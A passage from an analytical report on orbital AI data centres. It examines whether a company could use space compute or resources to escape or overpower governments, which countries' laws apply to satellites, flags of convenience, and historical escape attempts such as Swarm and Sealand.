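A company would need far more compute to outgrow the rest of the world than to stage a coup. It would need the vast majority of the world's supply, and today even the five largest owners together have only 71%. The compute could be on the ground, but orbit could help if the company could expand faster there than others could on Earth. Even on Forethought's fast path, though, SpaceX would have only about as much compute in orbit by the end of 2030 as forecasters expect others to add on Earth, far short of the vast majority.

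### Capturing resources in space

Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches Earth. Davidson argues that a leader who captured much of the rest could make a temporary advantage permanent. Suppose a country produces 90% of the world's output only because its technology is better. Technology cannot improve forever, so others eventually catch up. But if the country has meanwhile taken 90% of the asteroids and sunlight in the Solar System, it still has most of the energy and raw materials after everyone has the same technology.

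In this example, the country's share of space matches its share of the economy, so expanding into space preserves its lead without increasing it. Expansion would turn a modest lead into dominance only if the competition for space were winner-takes-all, so that a country with 60% of world output could take more than 90% of the resources. Forethought leaves open whether this is possible.

The best reason to think one company could overpower governments is compound growth. If solar-powered factories in space could copy themselves once a year, a company with a five-year head start would have 32 times as many factories as it began with by the time anyone else started. Five years is the upper end of Forethought's estimate of SpaceX's lead in heavy rockets. However, a competitor starting five years later could match a $1 billion project by spending $32 billion at the start, which a large government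 could afford. Competitors would also have little reason to wait five years once they saw what the factories could do, and in the meantime they could use the same self-copying machines to expand on Earth. The leader would therefore need to grow unnoticed for a long time or keep others out by force, and nobody has shown that either is feasible.

Control of satellites alone would probably not secure lasting power on Earth, because governments could switch to cables, atomic clocks and other backups, and could destroy satellites that an attacker could not replace. SpaceX could replace its own satellites, but only from factories and launch pads on the ground.

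Capturing the Solar System's resources is the only one of these routes that has to happen in space, and it has little to do with orbital data centres. It would require mines, factories and vast solar arrays, mostly far beyond the orbits in SpaceX's licence. All one million Starmind satellites would generate 250 gigawatts at their peak, about 1/700,000 of the sunlight that reaches Earth. No self-copying industry exists, on Earth or in space. The computers needed to design and run one could stay on the ground until it was large enough to build its own.

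## Which country's law applies to a computer in orbit

A company would not need to overpower governments if it could put its computers where no law applied. Some commentators think orbit is such a place. JURIST's *Orbital data centers and the legal vacuum threatening AI governance* (2026) calls orbital data centres "Legal Ghost Ships", out of reach of any democratic audit or subpoena. Lawyers who advise satellite companies tend to disagree. Lupi and de Sá e Frade's *In orbit* (2026) says that computers in orbit are still subject to regulation.

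The lawyers are right about jurisdiction. At least one country's law applies to any registered satellite, and several countries' laws usually apply to the data on it. The commentators have a better case that the treaties are vague, or that a government may struggle to enforce its laws.

### The space treaties

The basic law of space is the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, which more than 110 countries have joined, including the United States, China, Russia and India. The Liability Convention (1972) and the Registration Convention (1975) add detail to it. A United Nations collection (2002) contains the text of all three treaties.

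Article II of the Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating any part of space by claiming sovereignty over it or by using or occupying it. Even if SpaceX fills the band of altitudes in its licence with satellites, the band will not become American territory. Law in orbit therefore has to rest on something other than territory.

A country's law can apply in places that no country owns, such as the high seas. A ship in the middle of the Atlantic sails under the flag of the country that registered it, and that country's law applies on board. If one sailor stabs another on a Panamanian ship, Panama can prosecute. If the attacker is Indian, India can prosecute too, because its criminal law covers Indian citizens anywhere in the world.

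Under Article VIII of the Outer Space Treaty, the country that has a satellite on its register "shall retain jurisdiction and control" over it while it is in space, roughly as a country does over ships that fly its flag. Going into orbit doesn't change who owns the satellite or its parts. Article VIII does not make the registering country's jurisdiction exclusive, so other countries can still make rules for the people who run or use the satellite.

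Under the Registration Convention, only a launching state can register a satellite. A country is a launching state if it launches the satellite, procures the launch, or provides the territory or facility for it. If several countries qualify, they must agree on which one will register the satellite. For a SpaceX satellite launched from Texas or Florida, the obvious choice is the United States.

Article VI of the Outer Space Treaty makes countries internationally responsible for their "national activities" in space, even when a company carries them out, and requires the company to have "authorization and continuing supervision by the appropriate State Party". This is stricter than the usual rule on Earth. The United States is responsible if an American company breaches the treaty in orbit, whereas Germany would not normally be responsible if a German carmaker broke the law in Brazil.

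Article VII makes every launching state liable for damage the satellite does to other countries or their people. Under the Liability Convention, a launching state must pay for damage on the ground or to aircraft in flight even if nobody was at fault, but it pays for damage to another country's satellite only if someone was. In 1978 a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor on board broke up over northern Canada. Canada claimed about six million Canadian dollars, and the Soviet Union paid three million.

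These rules suit falling debris much better than data centre failures. The Convention defines "damage" as death, injury, harm to health, or loss of or damage to property. Lupi and de Sá e Frade point out that it does not address purely economic losses, and that the most likely losses from an orbital data centre are breaches, interrupted service and lost data. The Convention also excludes harm to the launching state's own nationals, so an American customer could not use it against the United States over an American satellite.

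Companies cannot bring claims under the Convention themselves. They have to persuade a government to bring a claim through diplomatic channels, and governments may be reluctant, according to *Navigating The Challenges Of Data Center Growth* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Foley Hoag. If the two governments cannot settle, a three-member commission can rule on the claim, but its ruling binds them only if they have agreed to be bound.

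Fault for a collision is also hard to prove. Foley Hoag describes a near miss between a European Space Agency satellite and a Starlink satellite. There was no rule on which one should move, and a bug in SpaceX's paging system had kept the Starlink operator from learning that the risk had increased. The agency's head of space safety concluded that no one was to blame.

### American law in orbit

The treaties bind countries and leave each of them to control its companies through national law. In the United States, an orbital data centre may need three kinds of permission:

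- **Launch.** The FAA licenses launches and re-entries. Its authority covers launches from American soil and also launches by American companies anywhere else. It reviews payloads too, and can block one that would endanger public safety or national security.
- **Radio.** The FCC licenses the satellite's transmissions and attaches conditions on matters such as debris, as it did for Starmind.
- **Exports.** The Commerce and State Departments control the transfer of satellites, advanced chips and related technology to foreign countries and foreign nationals. Shipping a satellite to India for launch is an export. Launching the same satellite into space from Florida is not.

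None of these is a licence to run AI. A company could satisfy all three sets of officials without telling any of them which models its satellites would run or for whom.

Other American statutes apply whether or not an agency has issued a licence. Congress amended patent law in 1990 so that using an invention on a space object under American jurisdiction or control generally counts as using it in the United States. Federal law on serious crimes such as murder and assault also covers American-registered spacecraft, although Congress plainly wrote that provision with astronauts in mind.

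The most important example for a data centre is the Stored Communications Act, which lets American investigators use warrants and subpoenas to obtain data from certain service providers. Microsoft resisted when the Justice Department tried to make it hand over emails stored in Ireland. In 2018 Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to produce data in their control whether it is "within or outside of the United States". Foley Hoag concludes that orbit would probably count as outside, and that a data centre launched from the United States would remain subject to these laws.

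The law is less clear when a statute does not mention places outside the country. American courts generally presume that such a statute applies only within the United States. Two cases from 1993 tested that presumption in Antarctica, most of which the United States treats as belonging to no country. In *Smith v. United States*, the Supreme Court held that a widow could not sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act over her husband's death there. In *Environmental Defense Fund v. Massey*, a federal appeals court applied an environmental law to a plan to burn waste at an American research station, partly because officials had made the decision in the United States. SpaceX also makes its decisions in the United States, which would help a regulator trying to apply an ordinary statute to Starmind.

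### The EU's proposed Space Act

The EU wants to regulate satellites according to where their operators do business. In June 2025 the European Commission proposed a Space Act with common rules on safety, resilience and environmental sustainability. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation on the safety, resilience and sustainability of space activities* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a system under negotiation in which European operators would need a certificate, others would have to register, and the EU would list both in a single repository. A Texan company with American-registered satellites would therefore have to meet European standards to sell its services in France.

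Operators from countries whose rules the EU accepts as equivalent would have a separate route. American companies would not qualify automatically, according to The Journal of Space Commerce, and the draft would not protect their existing contracts. The American government filed comments on the Commission's draft in November 2025 and was reviewing a revised text in spring 2026, according to the Office of Space Commerce's *EU Space Act Update (April 2026)*.

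It is uncertain whether the Act would cover AI computing. Lupi and de Sá e Frade expect it not to regulate orbital data centres specifically. But the versions they studied restrict the sale of "space-based data" and seem to define this as data received from outer space. Read literally, that definition could include an answer that an AI model works out in orbit and sends to Paris. The Council's revised text is narrower, applying only where such data makes up all or a decisive part of a service. It might still cover a company that sold only answers from orbit, but probably not a bank that occasionally used an orbital model.

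The Act is not yet law. The European Parliament's industry committee approved its version on 19 November 2026 by 72 votes to one, with two abstentions, according to WH Partners' *One Small Step For The EU Space Act* (2026). The committee wants to limit each finding of equivalence to four years, renewable once for one year, and to grant it only to countries that open their markets to European operators. The Brussels Times' *MEPs back EU ‘Space Act’ as orbital congestion doubles in three years* reports that the committee also backed opening negotiations with the member states.

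The EU's space commissioner, Andrius Kubilius, had hoped for a deal on the EU Space Act in the second half of 2026, according to Agence Europe's *Member states note progress on space act*. He discussed the proposal with Italy's industry minister on 3 December, but the ministry announced neither an agreed text nor a date for adoption, according to LSDI's *EU Space Act, Urso incontra Kubilius*. In May, the member states were still asking how the Act would affect their own liability under the space treaties.

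### Why several countries' laws apply at once

A country can claim authority over an orbital data centre because the satellite is on its register, the operator is one of its companies, the users live there, or something done in orbit has substantial effects there. One country's claim doesn't remove another's. Data centres on the ground already face the same overlap, except that the country where the building stands takes the place of the country of registry.

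Claims of jurisdiction based on a company's nationality already cover many data centres abroad. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) catalogued 775 existing and planned data-centre projects outside the United States, worth $360 billion. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by value. For projects reportedly meant for AI, the figures were 27% and 56%.

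Richardson and colleagues then estimated how much of the world's computing the American government could claim authority over. They took an outside estimate that 54% of capacity is in the United States, and added the American-operated share of the rest:

$$0.54 + 0.46 \times 0.48 \approx 0.76$$

The 76% figure is only a rough guide. The 54% comes from a report on very large ("hyperscale") data centres, and the study uses money invested as a stand-in for computing power. The study also found no operator for 36% of the value outside the United States. If American companies run the same proportion of those projects as of the rest, the total rises to about 88%. But China publishes little about its data centres, so the true figure could be lower. The data also end in 2024, before much of the recent construction. Even so, the study is good evidence that many governments have paid for "sovereign"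 data centres over which the US government can also claim authority.

Moving data centres into orbit would strengthen the United States' legal authority over computers run by American companies. When an American company runs a data centre in Ireland, Ireland has authority because the building is there, and the United States has authority because the company is American. If the company moved the same chips to an American-registered satellite, Ireland would lose its territorial claim, and the United States would gain a second claim because the satellite is registered there. India's data centre policy encourages companies to keep servers on Indian soil, but India could not claim territorial authority over servers in orbit.

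A country without the servers can still regulate how companies treat its residents. In the United States, New York's and California's laws on data breaches protect people who live in those states, wherever the company is. Giannoni-Crystal (2026), in *Will In-Space Data Centers Take Privacy Laws Beyond Earth?*, thinks the same reasoning would cover a breach in orbit. She also finds four grounds on which the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) could apply there:

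1. The company processes the data as part of the activities of an office or other stable presence in the EU.
2. It deliberately offers goods or services to people in the EU.
3. It monitors the behaviour of people in the EU.
4. An EU country's law applies under international law, as it does on a ship registered in that country. By analogy, this would include a satellite on an EU country's register.

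Foley Hoag sees a possible loophole in the second and third grounds. The GDPR's first ground explicitly applies wherever the processing takes place, but the other two, which cover companies with no presence in the EU, do not include those words. The loophole looks small, because these two grounds exist to regulate companies outside the EU, which usually keep their servers outside it too. They would achieve very little if the processing had to happen in Europe. Foley Hoag also warns that a company using orbit to avoid the GDPR would be taking a meaningful risk.

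A more basic objection is that the EU may be claiming too much jurisdiction over foreign companies. Giannoni-Crystal quotes a 2024 report from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's privacy regulators, that calls the lawfulness of such claims "questionable at best". This doubt applies as much to a server on the ground in Virginia as to one in orbit.

### One user, one satellite and three legal systems

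Suppose that Marta, who lives in Vienna, uses a translation app from an Indian company. The app has a German version and charges in euros. The Indian company rents computing from an American one, which translates Marta's messages on an American-registered satellite launched from Florida. At least four authorities can make rules for some part of this:

| Authority | Ground | Examples of its rules |
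|---|---|---|
| United States | The satellite is on its register, the operator is American, and the launch was from its territory | Launch and radio licences; warrants for stored data |
| EU, including Austria | Marta is there, and the Indian company aims the app at people there | GDPR; the EU's AI Act, where an AI system's output is used in the EU |
| India | The company selling the app is Indian and works in India | Company and tax law; parts of its data protection law |
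| Any country with a ground station that the satellite uses | The station is on its territory | Radio and telecommunications licences for the station |

The GDPR would apply to the Indian company because it offers Marta a service, and probably to the American operator because it processes her data for that service. India's Digital Personal Data Protection Act would protect her less, because it relaxes many duties when Indian companies handle data about people abroad under contracts with foreigners. A user in Delhi would have more protection under the Act, even with the same satellite and companies.

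The GDPR also restricts transfers of personal data to a "third country", meaning one outside the EU. Foley Hoag notes that outer space is not a country, so it is unclear whether sending data there counts. Lupi and de Sá e Frade raise the same question about a satellite registered outside the EU. This may not matter much in Marta's case, because the data goes to a company in the United States, which is certainly a third country. The problem would be harder if an Austrian company ran its own satellite registered in the United States, since no foreign company would then receive the data.

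These laws can also conflict. If an American court issued a warrant for Marta's messages, the CLOUD Act would require the operator to produce them. But the GDPR recognises a foreign court's demand for personal data only if it is based on an international agreement. Without one, the operator would need another lawful ground for the transfer. The operator could ask the American court to take European law into account, but might still have to break one law to obey the other. Foley Hoag identifies a similar conflict between the CLOUD Act and China's rules on keeping personal data inside the country.

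Foley Hoag also suggests that a Chinese-launched satellite might satisfy those Chinese rules, because China would have jurisdiction over it. This is doubtful because Article VIII gives the registering country authority over a satellite but does not make the satellite part of its territory. The answer would depend largely on how Chinese regulators interpreted their own law.

### Flying over a country does not change the law

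A satellite does not come under the law of each country it passes over, although people commonly think it does. National Law Review's *When Satellites Think for Themselves* (2026) describes an American orbital data centre passing over the United States, the EU, China and Russia, with China and Russia asserting that their laws apply while it is overhead. LaRivee and Petit similarly ask, in *In space, everyone can hear you stream* (2026), whether the data on a satellite might belong to the countries below.

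A country has sovereignty over its airspace, so an aircraft that crosses the border comes under its law. That sovereignty stops where space begins. Countries have never agreed on the exact height, but most proposals are close to 100 kilometres, and Starmind's licence begins at 500. Above that boundary, Article II rules out claims of sovereignty, and Article VIII leaves jurisdiction with the country of registry while the satellite is in space. In the 1976 Bogotá Declaration, a group of equatorial countries claimed the stretches of geostationary orbit above them, but other countries rejected the claim.

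If the law depended on which country a satellite was above, it would change several times during one long computing task, since a satellite at 500 kilometres crosses Austria in less than a minute and a half. National Law Review is also wrong that such a satellite passes over every jurisdiction on Earth every 90 to 120 minutes, because a single orbit follows one narrow track. The Starmind satellites in orbits inclined 30 degrees to the equator would never fly further north than about the latitude of Cairo, so they would never pass over Vienna. The GDPR would still protect Marta's data on them, because she is in Vienna.

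The countries a satellite passes over do have authority over what happens on their own soil. India can require a licence for a satellite terminal in Mumbai, or forbid Indian banks to use orbital computing, whether or not a satellite is overhead.

### Where the treaties are vague

Several laws apply in JURIST's own example of a legal vacuum. The United States has jurisdiction over a SpaceX satellite, and the data it carries is subject to European or Indian privacy law. JURIST's main objection is that no treaty obliges the United States to enforce those privacy laws, which is true. LaRivee and Petit argue that no legal framework settles who owns data in space or where it may go. No single framework settles those questions for a data center in Virginia either. Contracts, privacy law and intellectual property law settle them together, and they can do the same for a satellite.

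Three parts of the treaties are more troublesome. Article VI leaves supervision to the "appropriate" country without defining the word. JURIST misquotes it as "Launching State", which would give a clearer answer. If a Singaporean company ran its satellites from a control room in Canada and launched them from Florida, then Singapore, Canada and the United States could each be the appropriate supervisor, and each could leave the job to the others. The gap makes little difference to Starmind, because SpaceX's nationality, launch sites and registry all point to the United States, but it matters more for a company that can choose among countries.

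The treaties also set no standard for "continuing supervision", so a government could monitor a constellation day and night or just collect a form once a year. The Registration Convention requires it to tell the UN only the launching state, an identifying number, the date and place of launch, the basic orbit and the satellite's "general function". It need not name the owner or describe the software. Article XII of the Outer Space Treaty lets countries visit each other's stations on the Moon, with advance notice and on a reciprocal basis, but the treaty gives no such right for satellites in orbit. National Law Review raises the concern that nobody can physically audit an orbital data centre, and the treaties don't require governments to find another way to check one.

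The hardest cases involve satellites that carry several parties' hardware or software. A space object includes its component parts, so a French company's rack of chips on an American satellite would normally come under American jurisdiction. Countries can agree to divide jurisdiction differently. On the International Space Station, each partner keeps jurisdiction over its own modules. Giannoni-Crystal argues that the GDPR could apply to a payload that an EU country had registered. Without an agreement, France and the United States might both claim jurisdiction over the rack.

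Software is harder still, because a company can upload it years after the launch. The United States would have jurisdiction over the satellite that ran it, but the treaty does not settle which country must supervise the company that wrote it or the customer that uses it. If renting a chip in orbit counts as an activity in outer space, Marta's Indian translation company needs India's authorisation under Article VI, and anyone who asks a chatbot there a question may need their own government's authorisation too. If it doesn't count, an AI developer could run its most capable model on another company's satellites, and the developer's government would have no treaty duty to supervise it.

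## Whether a company can change or leave its country's jurisdiction

American law applies to SpaceX's satellites because the company, its launch sites and the register are all American. A company that wanted different law could try to change those facts. People use the word "escape" for four different ways of doing so:

1. choosing a lenient state at the outset;
2. moving from the present state to another;
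3. belonging to no state;
4. becoming a state.

A company that chooses its jurisdiction or moves to another still has a government above it, though that government may be too weak to discipline it. To have no government above it, the company would have to belong to no state or become one itself.

### Flags of convenience

Shipowners have registered ships in lenient states for about a century. The country that registers a ship sets the rules for its safety, its officers' qualifications and its crew's working conditions. An owner in Athens can register a ship in a foreign country with lower fees and looser standards, a practice known as using a flag of convenience. In the worst cases, that country collects the fee but does very little inspection.

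The law of the sea requires a "genuine link" between a ship and its flag, but each country sets its own conditions for registration. In 1999 an international tribunal held that other countries cannot challenge a registration because the link is missing. Ships registered without such a link remain a problem, according to *Towards 'Flags of Convenience' in Space?* (von der Dunk, 2012). Defective ships still have to call at ports, where inspectors can act against them. Dutch inspectors, for example, can detain a ship in Rotterdam until its owner repairs it. Countries can't do this with satellites, because satellites never come into port.

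Space law has no genuine-link rule, but only a launching state may register a satellite, which limits the choice of register. A company could still help a small country qualify, for example by having that country's government procure the launch. Countries have not agreed on what counts as procuring a launch.

Von der Dunk thinks liability discourages countries from offering flags of convenience in space. The owner of a badly run ship normally pays for the damage it causes, but when a satellite causes damage, the victim's government can claim an unlimited amount from the launching states. Those states must then recover what they can from the company. In 2012 France capped that recovery at about €60 million per launch and the United States at no more than $500 million, which left taxpayers to cover anything larger. But von der Dunk warned that as more countries entered the business, one of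 them might take the risk for short-term gain. He wanted a genuine-link rule for space before any country had a reason to oppose it.

The Liability Convention covers physical damage but not lost data or breaches of privacy, so liability gives a country good reason to care about debris but little reason to care about AI. A country could therefore regulate collisions strictly while leaving computing lightly regulated, which an AI company would want.

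Joseph Yaffe, an executive at the space company Aetherflux, argues for a "digital flag state" rule in Bloomberg Law's *‘Digital Flag State’ Rule Would Give Space Law a Regulatory Boost* (2026). Data in orbit would be subject only to the law of the satellite's state of registry until it came back to Earth. Yaffe wants certainty for customers such as banks, and he would make operators prove that their hardware was secure. European privacy law can currently protect a European's data on any country's satellite, but under Yaffe's rule a company could choose which privacy law applied to data in orbit by choosing where to register its satellites.

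American companies have less freedom to choose a jurisdiction, because an American citizen or company needs a US licence to launch from anywhere in the world. From 1999 the Sea Launch consortium launched rockets from a floating platform in the Pacific. The platform and its control ship originally flew the Liberian flag, but von der Dunk notes that American licensing dealt with most safety matters. In 1998 Boeing, the largest partner, paid $10 million to settle charges that it had broken export rules while working with the project's Russian and Ukrainian partners.

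A foreign company that Americans control can launch from a foreign country without an American licence, unless the two governments have agreed that the United States has jurisdiction over the launch. SpaceX might set up a subsidiary in Australia to do this, but American export controls would still cover the rockets, their designs and the advanced chips.

Leicht suggests that companies might look for launch sites abroad, partly to escape the US government. He lists Norway, Sweden, Scotland, New Zealand, Canada and Australia as democratic places with a good route over the ocean to the near-polar orbits that suit orbital computing. All are close partners of the United States. Leicht also expects that new sites would take a long time to build and that getting permits would take even longer.

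### Swarm's launch from India

In December 2017 the FCC refused Swarm Technologies, a Californian start-up, permission for four tiny satellites because it was concerned about tracking them, according to ARRL's *FCC Reaches $900,000 Settlement in Unauthorized Satellite Launch Case*. Swarm launched them abroad the next month on an Indian government rocket, then exchanged signals with them from ground stations in the state of Georgia for more than a week.

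Swarm admitted what it had done only after the FCC found out, according to the FCC's *In the Matter of Swarm Technologies, Inc* (2018). It agreed to pay $900,000 and follow a five-year compliance plan. FCC Commissioner Michael O'Rielly thought the penalty was probably too small to deter anyone, but expected the bad publicity to be a deterrent (*Statement of Commissioner Michael O'Rielly*, 2018). The FCC did not open proceedings on whether Swarm was fit to hold licences, and SpaceX bought the company in 2021.

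Swarm launched from India but remained under American jurisdiction because the company and its ground stations were in the United States. O'Rielly added that the FCC's rules bind anyone who wants to serve the American market. By the time the FCC acted, however, the satellites were in orbit, and it could fine Swarm but not bring them back. The problem was minor because there were only four satellites, each smaller than a paperback book. If a company did the same with thousands of computing satellites, its government would have to deal with a working constellation, and a fine of this size would be trivial.

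### Rwanda's 300,000 satellites

Some companies already choose which government represents them at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. Only governments can file plans there, but they file them for companies. In 2021 Rwanda filed for a constellation of 337,320 satellites, according to *One million (paper) satellites* (Falle, Wright and colleagues, 2023). The New Times' *Rwanda files to acquire over 300,000 satellites* gives a total of 327,320 for two constellations. Media reports linked the plan to E-Space, a French company with an American founder.

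Companies probably compare countries' fees and scrutiny before choosing where to file for their satellite networks, and Falle and colleagues think this could produce flags of convenience. Norway, Germany and the United States had all filed for SpaceX. In October 2023, SpaceX also filed through Tonga for a network of 29,988 satellites, according to de Selding's *SpaceX files 29,988-satellite W-band network, using Kingdom of Tonga as regulatory home*.

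Rwanda welcomed the competition. An official at its space agency told Space Intel Report that the agency's regulatory work was "competitive on the global scale", and the agency contrasted its filing with SpaceX's failure to get full American approval for nearly 30,000 Starlink satellites. Falle and colleagues see such filings as a way for smaller countries to enter a growing industry, and do not accuse Rwanda of bad faith.

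Most of these satellites will probably never fly. E-Space's chief executive spoke of at least 30,000 satellites, and another executive spoke of "just a few thousand", according to The Conversation's *Over the past six years, governments proposed launching over one million satellites*. Air&Cosmos' *1 million de satellites, xAI* reports that the Rwandan project appeared to be dead by February 2026.

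An ITU filing also gives a company much less than a ship's flag does. It is a claim to radio frequencies, which matter less to a constellation that communicates mostly by laser. It doesn't make Rwanda a launching state or end France's authority over a French company. To offer a flag of convenience, Rwanda would have to procure the launches, register hundreds of thousands of satellites and accept liability for them.

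### Selling satellites that are already in orbit

A company could instead launch under one country's law and then sell the satellites to an owner in another. The space treaties do not mention such sales, and countries have handled them inconsistently. Liameti, Brouma and Anagnostopoulou (2021), in *Transfer of Ownership In-Orbit*, describe three cases:

- When Hong Kong returned to China in 1997, two AsiaSat satellites moved from the British register to the Chinese one. This was straightforward because China was also a launching state.
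- A Swedish company bought a British satellite in 1996. Sweden registered it in 1999 without being a launching state, and the UN accepted the registration. When the satellite retired, Britain was the country that notified the UN.
- A French company launched Spot-7 on an Indian rocket in 2014 and soon handed it over to Azerbaijan. No country registered it at the time.

The Netherlands took another approach with New Skies, a Dutch company that received five working satellites from the intergovernmental organisation Intelsat in 1998, according to SpaceDaily (1998). New Skies later took delivery of two more after foreign companies had put them in orbit. In its *Note verbale dated 29 July 2003* (2003), the Permanent Mission of the Netherlands to the United Nations said that the Netherlands was neither the launching state nor the state of registry of those two satellites, but that it was responsible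 for their operation and had jurisdiction and control over them. It said the same about a retired Intelsat satellite in its *Note verbale dated 18 February 2004*.

The Dutch position is hard to reconcile with the Outer Space Treaty, which gives jurisdiction to the state of registry. Liameti and colleagues defend the general idea, because a country can supervise its own company much better than a foreign one that has bought a satellite on its register. If other governments agreed, a company could change the law governing its satellites by selling them to an affiliate abroad. The launching states would remain liable for damage, so they would have good reason to object.

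New Skies was still subject to American regulators even though it was a Dutch company. In 2004 private equity funds arranged to buy it through another Dutch company, and the buyer needed the FCC to approve the transfer of New Skies' American licences. According to the FCC (2004), US government agencies agreed not to object if the FCC made its approval conditional on commitments the buyer had given them.

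### Moving the company itself

If an American company moved abroad under a new foreign parent, the United States would generally still tax it as an American company if its old shareholders kept at least 80% of the parent. A wealthy owner who gave up American citizenship would owe tax as if he had sold all his assets the day before. The president could block a sale to a foreign buyer on national-security grounds, and foreign ownership would put the company's classified contracts at risk.

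In 2024 SpaceX moved its legal home only from Delaware to Texas, soon after a Delaware judge cancelled Musk's pay package at Tesla. It currently has little reason to leave the United States, because it has just won what Jewett (2026), in *FCC Approves SpaceX’s 1-Million Satellite Orbital Data Center Constellation*, calls a sweeping approval.

Spreading a business across several countries may obstruct the law more than leaving one country would. kenradio's newsletter essay *The Autonomous Cloud Above Earth* calls this "jurisdictional design", with the parent company in one country, the investors in another, and assembly and launch elsewhere. Each country still has some authority, but an investigator may need help from several to find out who controls a satellite.

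### Ships and forts that tried to belong to no state

At sea, belonging to no state mostly means having no protection. Any country's warship may board a stateless ship, and no government will complain on the owner's behalf.

Britain's pirate radio stations tried to operate just outside British jurisdiction. In 1964, when the BBC had a monopoly on radio, Radio Caroline began broadcasting pop music from a ship outside the three-mile limit of British waters. Others followed and attracted millions of listeners.

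Parliament responded by cutting the stations off from the shore. The Marine, &c., Broadcasting (Offences) Act 1967 made it a crime for British people to work for them, supply them or advertise on them. Most had closed by the time it took effect that August. Caroline kept going with Dutch supplies until March 1968, when a Dutch company towed away its two ships over unpaid debts.

Roy Bates, who had run another pirate station, occupied Roughs Tower, a wartime anti-aircraft platform about seven miles off the coast of Suffolk. In September 1967 he declared it the independent Principality of Sealand. In 1968 an English court dismissed firearms charges against him and his son because the tower was outside British waters. Britain extended its waters to 12 miles in 1987, and they now include the tower.

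In 2000 a start-up called HavenCo put servers on Sealand and promised to keep governments from getting its customers' data. The law professor James Grimmelmann studied its failure in *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law* (2012). HavenCo found only about a dozen customers, mostly online casinos, and its internet connection was poor. Its offer had limited value because the customers lived in countries with courts and police. Ryan Lackey, the founder who ran the servers, fell out with the Bates family, who ruled Sealand, and left in 2002. The family then took over the business. HavenCo had a contract with Sealand, but only the Bates family's own government could enforce it. A company that wants to own property and make binding agreements needs a legal system that is independent of the other party.

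Seasteaders, who want to build self-governing communities at sea, have had similar trouble. In 2019 Chad Elwartowski, an American, and his partner Supranee Thepdet were living in a floating cabin off Thailand, in what they believed were international waters. The Thai navy accused them of threatening the country's sovereignty and towed the cabin ashore after the couple fled. In 2020 Elwartowski and his associates bought a cruise ship to use as a floating community off Panama, but they could not insure it and had to sell it.

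A satellite that no country registered would also be subject to law. Its launching states would still be liable for it, and its owner's country would have a duty to supervise the owner. Orbit is harder for police to reach than Sealand, which is accessible by boat, but it is also harder to supply.

### The "free planet" clause

SpaceX has claimed freedom from governments on Mars but not in orbit. Starlink's 2020 terms of service put disputes about service on or in orbit around the Earth or the Moon under Californian law. Customers also had to recognise Mars as a "free planet" where "no Earth-based government has authority or sovereignty over Martian activities". The parties would settle disputes there through "self-governing principles".

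The space lawyer Antonino Salmeri replied in SpaceNews that year that the clause could not make Mars free. The Outer Space Treaty bars any country from owning Mars, but it also obliges the United States to authorise and supervise what an American company does there. A contract between SpaceX and a customer cannot cancel a treaty between governments. At most, it can affect how SpaceX and the customer resolve disputes with each other, and a court could still refuse to enforce it.

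### Becoming a state

The Montevideo Convention of 1933 gives the usual criteria for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. In 1978 a West German court rejected Sealand's claim to statehood because an artificial platform was not territory and the people on it were not a genuine national community. An orbital data centre has an even weaker claim, since nobody lives on it.

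Buying land and housing people on it doesn't make a company sovereign. Starbase has residents, boundaries and a mayor, but it is still part of Texas. To become independent, it would need the consent of the United States or the strength to secede without it. A large Martian settlement might one day have a population and a government, but its claim to territory would conflict with the Outer Space Treaty's rule against appropriating any part of space. Lawyers would argue about whether that rule bound a new state that had never signed the treaty.

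Lawyers also disagree about whether a state needs recognition from other states to exist. The declaratory view, which the Convention adopts, is that a state exists once it meets the criteria, while the constitutive view is that it exists only once other states recognise it.

Recognition matters a great deal in practice on either view. Somaliland has governed itself since 1991, with its own currency and elections, but no UN member recognised it until Israel did in December 2025. Without recognition it could not join the UN or borrow from the World Bank. A company that declared independence would be seeking recognition from governments with strong reasons not to encourage other companies to do the same.

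### The case for exit

The possibility of leaving can protect people from bad government. Pirate radio lost its legal battle, but the BBC launched a pop station, Radio 1, six weeks after the 1967 Act took effect and hired many of the pirates' presenters. Listeners got much of what they had wanted because the pirates had briefly operated outside the BBC's monopoly.

Leaving a country can also protect a company's founder from that country's government. Pavel Durov, who founded the social network VK, says he refused to give Russia's security service data on Ukrainian protesters who used it. He left Russia in 2014 and later ran the messaging service Telegram from Dubai. This protected him from Russia, but French police arrested him near Paris in August 2024 over crimes committed on Telegram. The company soon said it would give authorities more data about suspects.

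Some people would choose a country's jurisdiction because that country is strong enough to protect them. A proposal in The Space Review would put certain Taiwanese satellites under American ownership and jurisdiction, so that China could not interfere with them without interfering with American property. It is modeled on a Reagan-era policy of putting foreign ships under the American flag.

Countries that are neither superpowers nor poor have a different reason to want computing in orbit, which is to depend less on foreign cloud companies. kenradio's essay describes a coastal state that needs to find illegal fishing boats but relies on a foreign company's cloud to analyse images of its own waters. If it had its own satellites with AI chips on board, they could send the boats' positions straight to its coastguard. It would need only enough capacity to bargain with the big cloud companies.

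The Space Review rejects a different version of this idea, in which developing countries rent computing from American or Chinese constellations, because renting would deepen their dependence. Owning the satellites would avoid some of that dependence, but a country would still have to buy chips and launches abroad about every five years.

Competition between jurisdictions works best when the people who choose the rules bear the consequences. A town that taxes too much or neglects its schools loses residents. If a company launched a dangerous AI system under the flag of a country with lenient rules, most of the people at risk would live elsewhere and have no say in the choice. Shipping has the same problem, since a badly maintained tanker can pollute the beaches of countries that never registered it. This is a good argument against choosing a flag for its lax safety rules, but a poor one against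 a newspaper or messaging service leaving a dictatorship.

### What real independence would take

A company that wanted to ignore every government would need six things, and no company now has any of them outside a state's reach:

- **People.** It would need engineers and managers whom no government could arrest or bankrupt. Every company's staff live in some country. Leicht expects AI agents to do most AI research eventually, which would reduce this dependence but not end it while people still build the rockets.
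- **Chips.** It would need its own chip factories, along with the machines and materials to run them. SpaceX buys its processors, and its Terafab project would stand on some country's soil. Leicht adds that China dominates the supply of solar panels.
- **Launch.** SpaceX comes closest here, because it designs, builds and flies its own rockets. But the factories, fuel and launch pads are in the United States. Even a floating pad would need a port.
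- **Repair.** Nobody can yet replace broken chips in orbit at scale, so a constellation cut off from Earth would steadily lose capacity.
- **Revenue.** The customers are on Earth, and so are the banks. Cryptocurrency might get round the banks, but chipmakers that accepted it would still have to obey export laws.
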